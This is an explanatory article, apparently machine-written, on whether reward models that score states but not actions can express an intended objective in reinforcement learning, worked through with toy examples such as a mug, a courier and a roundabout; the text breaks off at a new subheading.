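# Reward models that see observations but not actions, and when they capture the intended objective

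## What a reward model is and what it can be given to look at

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, with plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, but not for most household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) opens with a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to calculate from the robot's sensors whether the table is clean. A rough approximation of the right reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even pushing a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when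 the robot works from camera pixels.

A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that outputs a reward for each step in place of a hand-written rule. People provide evidence of what they want by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. The function is fitted to this evidence, and the agent trains on its outputs. Someone still has to choose the function's inputs. For a kitchen robot, these might be a camera frame or a full description of the kitchen, and they might also include the command the robot has just sent to its arm. This choice partly determines what the function can reward, even before training.

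### One robot, one mug

Suppose a robot's only job is to move a dirty mug from the kitchen table to the sink. The *state* is a full description of the situation, including where the mug is, whether it is intact, and the angle and speed of every joint in the arm. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, requires this description to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so that the state and the next action together determine the probabilities of what follows.

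An *observation* is what the robot receives, such as one camera image, and it may leave things out. A cereal box may hide the mug, and a single frame doesn't show how fast the arm is moving. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, warns that the usual notation sometimes uses the symbol for the state, s, where the observation, o, would be more accurate. Notation for rewards is probably loose in the same way, so a formula containing r(s) may describe a network that receives only an image.

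An *action* is anything the agent can choose, from a motor voltage to a broad decision. In this example, the agent can carry the mug to the sink, toss it there, or wait. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The *dynamics* of the kitchen give the probability of each next state after each action in each state. Suppose carrying always gets the mug to the sink in one step, a toss lands it there intact 80% of the time and smashes it on the floor the other 20%, and waiting changes nothing. The example then needs only three states: mug on the table, mug in the sink, and mug in pieces. Once the mug is in the sink or in pieces, it stays that way.

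Suppose the reward is 1 for every step the mug spends in the sink and 0 for every other step. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a mug that stays in the sink forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite.

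The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The *action-value function* gives the expected return when the agent takes a given action and then follows the policy. With the mug on the table, carrying has an action-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and tossing has an action-value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, since pieces on the floor give no reward. If the robot's policy is to flip a fair coin between carrying and tossing, the value of that state is therefore 8.1.

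The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. For the coin-flipping robot, carrying has an advantage of 0.9 and tossing has an advantage of −0.9. The best policy always carries, and its value on the table is 9. Under that policy, the advantages are 0 for carrying, −1.8 for tossing and −0.9 for waiting one step before carrying. Under any optimal policy, a best action has an advantage of zero and any worse action has a negative advantage.

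The calculation included no reward for carrying. The immediate reward on the table is 0 whatever the robot does, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the three actions differ only in where they lead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the general result that a reward that depends on the state alone drops out of the choice of action, leaving only the expected value of the next states.

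### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A person who can do the chore can demonstrate it, and *inverse reinforcement learning* infers from demonstrations of good behaviour what reward would make that behaviour good. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was one of the earliest treatments within machine learning. Inferring a reward has an advantage over copying the demonstrator's movements, because a reward describes the task rather than one way of doing it. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

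In the simplest version the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's entire policy. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state. Write P₁ for the table of next-state probabilities under the demonstrated action, and Pₐ for the same table under some other action a. Ng and Russell proved that the demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, each entry of the following list is at least zero:

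(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The right-hand part, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R (where I is the identity matrix), gives the value of each state under the demonstrated policy. So the condition requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the demonstrated action as after any other action.

Suppose the demonstrator always carries the mug. In this kitchen, the condition then requires only that the sink have at least as high a reward as the table and at least as high a reward as the pieces on the floor. Rewards of 0 for the table, 1 for the sink and 0 for the pieces meet the condition, as do rewards of 0, 1 and −10. A reward of zero everywhere also meets it, and under that reward every policy is optimal.

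*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy. Its heuristic remedy is to pick, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the demonstrated policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. The Gradient describes a further preference for rewards that are small and mostly zero. These are reasonable tie-breakers, but the demonstrator's real reward need not be small or mostly zero.

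More data would not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns for a demonstrator who favours better actions but sometimes takes every action. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions consists of nk numbers. Even knowing the policy exactly gives only n(k − 1) constraints, which leaves n numbers undetermined. The mug example has nine unknowns and six constraints, so three numbers remain undetermined.

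### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues note that people cannot easily demonstrate a task to a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. People can often still recognise good behaviour, however. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and indicates which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. Pairs that can't be compared are discarded. The contractors who made these comparisons took three to five seconds on average for each one and gave several hundred to several thousand answers per task. Meanwhile, the agent keeps training against the current reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

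Nobody ever gives the reward model a score to reproduce. The link between its outputs and the human answers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Add up the rewards over each clip and call the totals R(A) and R(B). Then

P(the person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose clip A shows the robot carrying the mug and has a total of 2.0, while clip B shows a toss and has a total of 0.5. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the predicted probability that the person prefers the carrying clip is 7.39/9.04, or 82%. During fitting, the penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the person preferred the carrying clip and 1.70 if they preferred the toss. To shrink a large penalty, fitting raises the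 total of the preferred clip and lowers the total of the other.

Only the difference between the totals matters, much as the difference between two Elo ratings predicts who wins at chess. If the clips are of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues set its average to zero. They also did not discount rewards within a clip, which assumes the person doesn't care when in those two seconds the good thing happens. And they assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

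The person judges a whole clip, so the fitting procedure has to divide the clip's total reward among its steps, using the inputs available at each step. If clips of a mug being tossed keep losing comparisons, a model that receives actions can assign the low reward to the toss command, while a model that receives only images has to assign it to something visible, such as the mug in mid-air or pieces on the floor.

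*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still uses the formula, applying it to autonomous vehicles. Annotators compare two simulated drives and pick the more ethically appropriate one, and the reward depends on both state and action.

### The possible inputs

| Reward | Inputs | Something it could score in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| State-only, r(s) | the full state | the mug is in the sink |
| Observation-only, r(o) | what the sensors deliver | the camera image shows a mug in the sink |
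| State-action, r(s, a) | the state and the action taken in it | the robot tosses a mug that was on the table |
| Transition, r(s, a, s') | the state, the action and the next state | the robot tosses the mug and it ends up in pieces |

The three rewards on states, r(s), r(s, a) and r(s, a, s'), are *Markov rewards*, meaning that they don't depend on earlier history.

Ng and Russell assumed a state-only reward, r(s), as Cao and colleagues note, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several later methods that did the same. It writes this assumption as the constraint that r(s, a) = r(s, a') for every pair of actions, so a state-only reward is a state-action reward that ignores the action. Practice varies in work on learning rewards from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wrote their method with r(o, a), but in their Atari games they used the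 preceding four observations and left out actions. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also omitted actions in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

Scoring situations alone fits common advice about rewards. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". If a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, it may capture pieces but lose the game. Yet the same chapter suggests a small penalty for jerky movement when training a pick-and-place arm, which looks much like a "how". The advice is a sound warning against rewarding subgoals, but it is less helpful when people care how a task is done.

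Cao and colleagues point out that, for fixed dynamics, a designer can replace any r(s, a, s') with its average over the possible next states, which is an r(s, a), without changing the expected return. Suppose a transition reward gives a penalty of 5 for a toss that breaks the mug. If tosses break it 20% of the time, a flat penalty of 1 for every toss has the same effect on the expected return. However, the flat penalty depends on the breakage rate. If the owner puts down a rubber mat and breakage falls to 5%, the flat penalty should drop to 0.25, while the transition reward can stay the same. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers typically don't know the dynamics, in which case a transition reward may be easier to specify.

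### Stating the objective and finding it

The *intended objective* is what the people training the agent want it to do, whether or not any reward function encodes it. A reward model can fail to capture it for two separate reasons.

There may be no reward function with the given inputs that expresses the objective, in which case better data won't help. Suppose the robot becomes so good at tossing the mug that it always lands unbroken, but the owner still wants it carried. Carrying and tossing now start in the same state and end in the same state, so every r(s) scores them equally. An r(s, a) can penalize the toss. Adding the action isn't always enough, though, because *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

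Learning can also arrive at a different reward even when a suitable one exists. The rewards 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, −10 (for table, sink and pieces) fit the carrying demonstrator equally well, but they lead to different behavior when the robot's grip fails and it can only toss or wait. With 0, 1, 0, a toss is worth 7.2 and waiting forever is worth nothing, so the robot tosses. With 0, 1, −10, a smashed mug is worth −100 in the long run, a toss is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100) = −10.8, and the robot should leave the mug alone. The demonstrations contain no information about which of these the owner would want.

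Leaving out the action can never help with stating an objective, because r(s, a) can always ignore a. Any case for leaving it out has to come from learning, and the mug example provides one. A reward that gives 1 for carrying the mug off the table and 0 for everything else makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, but it contains nothing about the sink. In a kitchen where the same movement ends over the rubbish bin, a robot trained on that reward would put the mug in the bin. A state-only reward cannot represent a preference for the movement. It has three numbers to learn instead of the state-action reward's nine, which rules out many wrong answers, although the three numbers are still not unique because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

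## Which tasks a reward on states can express

Having just three numbers to learn helps the mug robot only if some choice of those numbers can express what the owner wants. When there are few states and the dynamics are known, a designer can check this by hand before collecting any demonstrations or comparisons. The calculation depends on how much time each policy spends in each state.

### Return as time spent in states

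Fix a starting state and a policy. At step t the agent has some probability of being in state s. Multiply that probability by γᵗ and add up over all steps. The total is the *state occupancy* of s under that policy:

d(s) = P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …

For every policy, the occupancies of all the states add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

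The expected return under a state-only reward is a sum over steps, with γᵗ times the expected reward at each step. Grouping the same terms by state instead gives

expected return = Σ d(s) r(s), summed over all states s.

In this formula, the return depends on the policy only through its state occupancies. If two policies have the same occupancy in every state, every state-only reward gives them the same return, so training the reward model on more data can't make it distinguish them.

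If two policies have occupancies d₁ and d₂ that differ in any state, some r(s) gives them different returns. For example, with r(s) = d₁(s) − d₂(s), the first policy's return exceeds the second's by the sum over states of (d₁(s) − d₂(s))², which is positive. But even if no other policy has the same occupancies as a given policy, there may be no r(s) that gives it a higher return than every other policy.

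*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* does the same calculation for rewards that depend on actions. It counts discounted visits to each state-action pair, and the return is the sum of each count times that pair's reward. Because these counts include actions, they can differ between policies that have the same state occupancies.

### A courier with a parcel

A courier robot stands at a garden gate with a parcel. It can carry the parcel to the door or throw it there, and we assume for now that either takes one step. Once the parcel is delivered or broken, it stays that way. The owner gives a reward of 1 for each step in the delivered state and 0 otherwise, with discount factor γ = 0.9.

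| Policy | Occupancy: at the gate | Delivered | Broken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Throw, never breaks | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Throw, breaks 20% of the time | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the mug, but the occupancies explain the result. Carrying and safe throwing have identical occupancies, so no choice of the three rewards can give them different returns. If throws break one parcel in five, 1.8 units of discounted time move from the delivered state to the broken one, and the reward deters throwing because of the breakage it causes.

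The deterrent must be stronger when throws break fewer parcels. Suppose that carrying takes two steps, because the courier has to walk up the path, while a throw still takes one. Carrying is now worth 8.1. If throws break only 5% of parcels, throwing is worth 8.55, so the courier throws. The owner can prevent this by giving the broken state a negative reward b. Throwing is then worth 8.55 + 0.45b, which is less than 8.1 when b is below −1. If throws break only 1% of parcels, b has to be below −9. If throws never break parcels, no value of b works, because the courier never visits the broken state.

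### Averaging over next states and over actions

Cao and colleagues describe how averaging a transition reward over next states gives a reward r(s, a) when the dynamics are fixed. This works because the dynamics alone determine how likely each next state is once the agent has acted, so the weights in the average are the same for every policy.

Averaging r(s, a) over actions in the same way would give an r(s) that depends on the policy it is supposed to evaluate, because the weights would have to be the policy's probabilities of taking each action.

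Suppose the owner gives −1 for throwing and 0 for carrying. For a courier that throws half the time, the average reward at the gate is −0.5, so putting −0.5 on the gate gives that courier the right return. But a courier that always carries would also get −0.5 instead of 0, and one that always throws would get −0.5 instead of −1. Because all three score the same, the averaged reward can't be used to choose between their policies.

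Some state-action rewards reduce to state-only ones. If throws break 20% of parcels, the owner can replace a penalty of 1 per throw with a reward of −0.56 for each step in the broken state, because each throw adds 1.8 to that state's expected occupancy and 1.8 × 0.56 is about 1. A reward on states can penalize throwing here because throwing changes the state occupancies.

A reward on only the next state, r(s'), can express the same tasks as r(s). It scores the same sequence of states one step earlier. This rescales the return and drops the starting state's reward, which is the same for every policy. A reward on a pair of successive states, r(s, s'), can express more tasks.

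### Going round in one direction

Suppose a robot drives around a roundabout with three exits, A, B and C, in clockwise order. From each exit, it can drive to either of the other two. Its owner wants it to always go clockwise, from A to B to C and back to A.

Since a state-only reward drops out of the choice of action, the robot's choice at A depends only on the values of B and C. Write V for the value of each exit under the clockwise policy. For clockwise to be the strictly better choice everywhere:

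- at A, V(B) must be greater than V(C);
- at B, V(C) must be greater than V(A);
- at C, V(A) must be greater than V(B).

Together these conditions require V(B) to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

The task still can't be expressed if ties are allowed. If each "greater than" becomes "at least as great as", the three values must be equal, and they are equal only when all three exits have the same reward. Every policy is optimal under such a reward. An observer who watched this robot and applied Ng and Russell's condition would therefore find only the degenerate solutions, the constant rewards.

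Comparing occupancies leads to the same answer and shows which policies score at least as well as clockwise driving. If the robot starts at a random exit, clockwise and anticlockwise driving both have an occupancy of 10/3 at every exit, so any reward on states scores them equally. If it always starts at A, the robot reaches B sooner by driving clockwise, so a reward for being at B gives clockwise driving a higher return than anticlockwise driving, but it gives shuttling a higher return than either.

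| Behaviour, starting at A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 3.69 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Shuttle between A and B | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Shuttle between A and C | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Go to B, then shuttle between B and C | 1 | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Mixing the three shuttling policies in proportions of 33.2%, 29.9% and 36.9% gives exactly the clockwise row. The clockwise return is therefore always a weighted average of the three shuttling returns, whatever rewards the owner puts on the exits. An average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it, so at least one way of shuttling earns at least as much as driving clockwise.

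The task is trivial to express if the reward can depend on actions. With a reward of 1 for each clockwise move and 0 for each anticlockwise one, always driving clockwise gives a return of 10, and a wrong turn at step t reduces the return by γᵗ. A reward on successive states, with 1 for A to B, B to C and C to A, works equally well here because the two possible moves from each place on the roundabout lead to different places. It would not work for the safe throw, because the courier passes from "at the gate" to "delivered" either way.

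### An exact test for observed behaviour

The roundabout argument assumes a robot that never turns the wrong way. People and learned policies are less consistent, and the degree of their inconsistency indicates how strongly they prefer one action to another. Cao and colleagues use this information to give an exact condition for when a state-only reward can explain a policy.

They assume an *entropy-regularised* agent. At each step it receives its reward plus a bonus, λ times the entropy of its choice, which is larger when the agent spreads its probability more evenly over the actions. The optimal policy for such an agent takes every action sometimes, with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the action-value with future bonuses included. A small λ makes the agent nearly deterministic. For any two actions a and a₀ it follows that

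λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

If the reward depends on the state alone, it cancels on the right, and only the expected values of the next states remain. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 5 states that a state-only reward explains the policy if and only if there is a list of numbers v(s), one per state, such that for every state s and action a

λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ Σ [P(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a₀)] v(s').

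The "only if" half is the cancellation just described. For the other half, take any v that solves the equations and set

r(s) = λ log π(a₀ | s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a₀) v(s') + v(s).

The equations imply that replacing a₀ with any other action gives the same number, so this is a reward on states, and v is its value function. This does not settle whether it is the only such reward.

Apply this to a robot that goes clockwise with probability 0.8 at every exit. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.386, so the equations are

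- at A: 1.386λ = γ[v(B) − v(C)]
- at B: 1.386λ = γ[v(C) − v(A)]
- at C: 1.386λ = γ[v(A) − v(B)]

The left-hand sides add up to 4.16λ and the right-hand sides to zero, so no v solves the equations. No state-only reward therefore explains even this loose preference for going clockwise, and the same would be true if the preference were only 51%.

By contrast, a robot that goes clockwise with probability 0.8 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.2 at C has logarithms of 1.386, 0 and −1.386, which add up to zero. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the solution puts v(B) 1.54 above the other two values, and the formula for r(s) gives rewards of 0, 2.46 and 0, up to a constant. The reward is highest at B, so the robot usually heads there from either side, and it leaves in either direction with equal probability.

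The test also applies to the courier. If throws never break anything, carrying and throwing have the same next-state probabilities and the right-hand side is zero. Only an even split between carrying and throwing at the gate then passes, so no state-only reward explains a courier that carries 90% of the time. If throws break 20% of parcels, a state-only reward can explain that courier by making each step with a delivered parcel worth 1.22 more than each step with a broken one (again with λ = 1). If throws break 2%, the gap has to be 12.2.

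A demonstrator who carries parcels because throwing them looks rude would pass the test in that last case, and a learner restricted to r(s) would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator is strongly averse to breakages. Passing shows that some state-only reward fits the behaviour, but not that the demonstrator was pursuing such a reward.

The equations also require exact equality, but an observer can only estimate the quantities in them. With finitely many demonstrations, a demonstrator whose reward is state-only will usually fail them slightly, so in practice the test needs some tolerance. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares v, which in a sense leaves as little as possible to be explained by the actions. On the roundabout, with a robot that goes clockwise 80% of the time, this v is the same at every exit, and the whole preference for clockwise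 is still attributed to the actions.

Rewards that depend on actions as well as states avoid this difficulty. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and for any function v, exactly one reward r(s, a) makes that policy optimal with v as its value function. In the roundabout example, choosing v = 0 gives a reward of λ log 0.8 for a clockwise move and λ log 0.2 for an anticlockwise one.

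### Tasks that defeat rewards on actions too

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, so the missing action is not always the reason that r(s) cannot express a task.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a task is something a designer has in mind before writing a reward. In the simplest version, it is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses this task if all the acceptable policies have the highest return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. A task can also be a ranking of policies or of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. The paper gives examples of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

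Its first example sounds almost the same as the roundabout. A robot on a grid, whose state is its position, should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes only these four policies optimal, and a general result in Skalse and Abate (2024), *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explains why. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set consists of all policies that keep to those lists. To make all four grid policies optimal, the designer must permit all four directions in every square, which makes zigzagging optimal too.

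"Always go clockwise" passes the same test, because its list of permitted actions has one entry at each exit. The reward in Skalse and Abate's proof is 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. So for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some r(s, a) makes it the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" for that reason. It is not trivial when the reward can't depend on actions, as the roundabout example shows with three states and two moves.

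The other example is a version of exclusive-or. Imagine a robot that alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it can press a red or a blue button. The owner wants it to use red in one room and blue in the other, and either arrangement will do. Since the buttons don't affect where the robot goes, its return is a contribution from the first room plus a contribution from the second. Then

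return(red, blue) + return(blue, red) = return(red, red) + return(blue, blue),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. The two acceptable policies cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones. The reward in one room would have to depend on what the robot does in the other.

A reward on states can express more tasks under a looser definition of success. Suppose the owner objects only to the policy that chooses blue in both rooms. If the three other policies must tie for best, the equation implies that blue-blue ties with them. If they only need to be better than blue-blue, a lower reward for blue in each room is enough. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes the two definitions for this reason. The exclusive-or task can't be expressed under either definition.

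A task can also be inexpressible for a trivial reason that is hardly a flaw in rewards. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they have the same return, so no reward can express a task that accepts one and rejects the other.

### Deciding by linear program

For a given task and environment, a computer can decide whether a suitable reward exists. The algorithm in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* does it in four steps when the task is a set of acceptable policies:

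1. List the *fringe*, meaning all the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Write down the constraints that all acceptable policies have equal return and that each fringe policy falls short of it by at least ε. These are linear in the unknown rewards, because returns are visits times rewards.
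4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε comes out positive, those rewards realise the task. If it doesn't, no reward does.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. A series of such improvements that starts from an unacceptable policy and ends in the acceptable set must include a policy on the fringe. So if the acceptable policies are better than every policy on the fringe, they are also better than every other unacceptable policy.

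A designer can run the same program for state-only rewards by using state occupancies in the second step. On the roundabout, the three policies that differ from the clockwise policy at one exit are the three shuttling policies in the table. The clockwise policy's state occupancy is a weighted average of theirs, so ε cannot be positive. If the designer uses state-action occupancies instead, the program finds a reward.

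The program takes as input a finite list of states and actions, the exact dynamics, the discount factor, the start state and the acceptable policies, which must be deterministic. It runs in polynomial time, but only if the rewards can be any numbers. If rewards are limited to a few values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward can produce a given ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Nobody could supply all these inputs for a real kitchen, so the program is useful for small models of a problem, where a negative answer can indicate a problem with the inputs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using it to detect when a state description omits something the task needs.

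Inexpressible tasks don't seem to be rare. The full paper reports tests of the program on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's actual wishes are presumably more orderly than random sets of policies, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a reward would fail to express them.

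A second experiment used the program to design a reward for a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, the agent steered at right angles to the direction it needed to go and relied on slips to make progress. An agent trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, makes slightly different policies optimal, so it led to slightly different behaviour.

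### One task in several environments

So far the dynamics have been fixed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also proves that a task can be expressible in each of two environments while no single reward works in both. The proof covers only rewards of the form r(s), not rewards in general.

In the proof's example, the agent starts at random in one of two rooms and has two buttons. In the first environment, button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first environment, this behaviour ends with the agent staying in room 1, so room 1 needs the higher reward. In the second, it ends with the agent staying in room 2, so room 2 needs the higher reward, and no single r(s) can meet both requirements.

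The paper reports a suspicion that similar cases exist for rewards with actions, but its own example isn't one, because a reward of 1 for the wanted button in each room and 0 for the other works in both environments. Skalse and Abate's construction extends this to any task that consists of a list of permitted actions for each state, since its reward of 0 or −1 doesn't depend on the dynamics. This assumes that the designer wants good behaviour from every state, including those the agent seldom reaches. The construction doesn't cover tasks that also rank the bad policies against one another, so the suspicion may well be right about those.

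If the owner really cares about ending up in room 1, though, the reward on buttons is the one that fails, like the reward that led to the mug ending up in the bin. Which reward still works when the environment changes depends on whether the task is about the buttons or the rooms.

### Several objectives, and caution about risk

Later work studies whole classes of tasks rather than isolated counterexamples. Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank mediocre ones correctly. Under this stricter standard, they prove that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks that combine several objectives or require caution about risk, even when the rewards can depend on actions.

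Suppose a courier serves two streets, making one delivery per step, and its owner judges it by the worse-served street. Serving only the first street gives that street a return of 10 and the other 0. Choosing the street by coin flip gives each an expected return of 5, which the owner prefers. A single reward would assign a weight w₁ to each delivery to the first street and w₂ to each delivery to the second. The coin flip would then earn 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is never more than the larger of 10w₁ and 10w₂, so serving only one of the streets always earns at least as much.

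Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then a fixed weighted sum of those objectives does too. Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward can therefore express "maximise the worst objective", "satisfy the first objective before considering the second" or "reach a threshold on one objective, then maximise the other", because these are not weighted sums.

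An ordinary agent prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, because the average is 5.5. Economists model a more cautious person by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the return before averaging. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a return that equals the logarithm, or any other curved function, of another Markov reward's return across all conceivable trajectories. The return can only be rescaled and shifted. In a particular environment, a designer may be able to work around this, for instance by lowering the reward of the broken state to make the courier more cautious about throwing. But finding such a repair requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the repair may not carry over to the next one.

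Another line of work uses axioms to characterise the preferences a Markov reward can represent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the central theorem, which comes from the 2022 paper *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. A Markov reward represents a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the standard conditions for maximising an expected utility, and a fifth condition called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth condition requires that putting the same first step in front of two possible futures shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ and has no other effect. The exclusive-or task violates this condition because the owner prefers blue after red and red after blue, so which future is preferred depends on the first step. "Always move in the same direction" violates it in the same way.

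The axioms treat the state and action at each step as a single unit. They determine which tasks a reward r(s, a) can express, but not which of those tasks a reward r(s) cannot.

### Memory in place of actions

The grid robot and the two-button robot need a record of what they did earlier, which a *reward machine* can provide. A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, changes its internal state when certain events occur and outputs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so standard training algorithms apply. For the grid robot, it is enough to store the direction of the first move and give a reward of 1 for each move that matches it.

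*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, an office robot that must complete several errands in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it completes them. The robot's position doesn't show which errands it has already done, so no Markov reward on positions can assign these values correctly. Adding the action doesn't help, because the last step into a room is the same whether or not the robot went to the right place first. A Markov reward can assign the values correctly if the state also includes a count of completed errands.

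A reward could instead depend on the entire history, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* cautions that the number of possible histories grows so rapidly with their length that it isn't clear anyone could learn such a reward. Adding a few well-chosen bits of memory to the state leaves far fewer cases to learn. Memory can also substitute for the missing action, because r(s) can depend on the last action if the designer records it in the state.

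### Where a state-only reward is enough

If a ranking of policies depends only on the time each policy spends in each state (the state occupancies), and some Markov reward expresses that ranking, then some r(s) expresses it too. Skalse and Abate don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theorem on several objectives. When each state's occupancy is treated as a separate objective, the theorem implies that a fixed weighted sum of the occupancies expresses the ranking, and the weight on each state is its reward r(s).

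In a fixed environment, if the owner would prefer one policy over another even though both spend the same discounted time in the same states, no r(s) can rank the policies correctly. Otherwise, including the action in the reward would not help express the task, and a task that r(s) still cannot express needs memory or a different kind of objective.

Many everyday tasks meet the criterion, including reaching a state and staying there (a delivered parcel, a docked vacuum cleaner), avoiding bad states, and making fixed trade-offs between such goals, such as weighing a late parcel against a wet one. Reaching a state quickly also meets it, because discounting already favours early arrival.

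A reward on states can also express concerns about how the agent acts, provided that the state records the relevant effects of its actions. For example, driving burns fuel and waiting doesn't, so a designer would naturally penalize fuel use in r(s, a). A reward on states can apply the same penalty if the state includes a meter of the fuel used so far. With γ = 0.9, the reward is −1/9 per step for each unit on the meter. A unit burned now stays on the meter from the next step onwards, with a total discounted weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the total penalty is exactly 1, the same as under a state-action reward of −1 per unit burned.

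Sometimes the designer wants one particular policy to be optimal and doesn't care how the reward ranks the others. A state-only reward can do this whenever each state can be given a score v(s) such that, in every state, the wanted action gives the highest average score for the next state. The designer then sets r(s) to v(s) minus γ times the average next-state score under the wanted action. This makes v the value function of the wanted policy, and no other action improves on it. If the wanted action gives a strictly higher average than every alternative, it is the only optimal choice. Ng and Russell's condition is the same requirement, stated in terms of rewards instead of scores.

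A reward on states can express the task of taking a shortest route to any fixed destination, by giving lower scores to states farther away. It can also favor carrying a parcel over throwing it when throws sometimes break the parcel, because "delivered" can score higher than "broken". When throws are harmless, the designer can at best make carrying and throwing score equally. A reward on states cannot express a patrol that must keep circling in one direction, unless the state records something about how the robot got to where it is.

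## Objectives that concern the act itself

In many tasks, such as a patrol that must circle in one direction, people care what the agent does as well as where it ends up. An owner may want a courier to use little effort, never throw parcels, tell customers the truth, stop when told to and handle things gently. A reward on states can express these wishes only if the act leaves a trace in the state, and some acts leave much clearer traces than others.

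### What an act leaves behind

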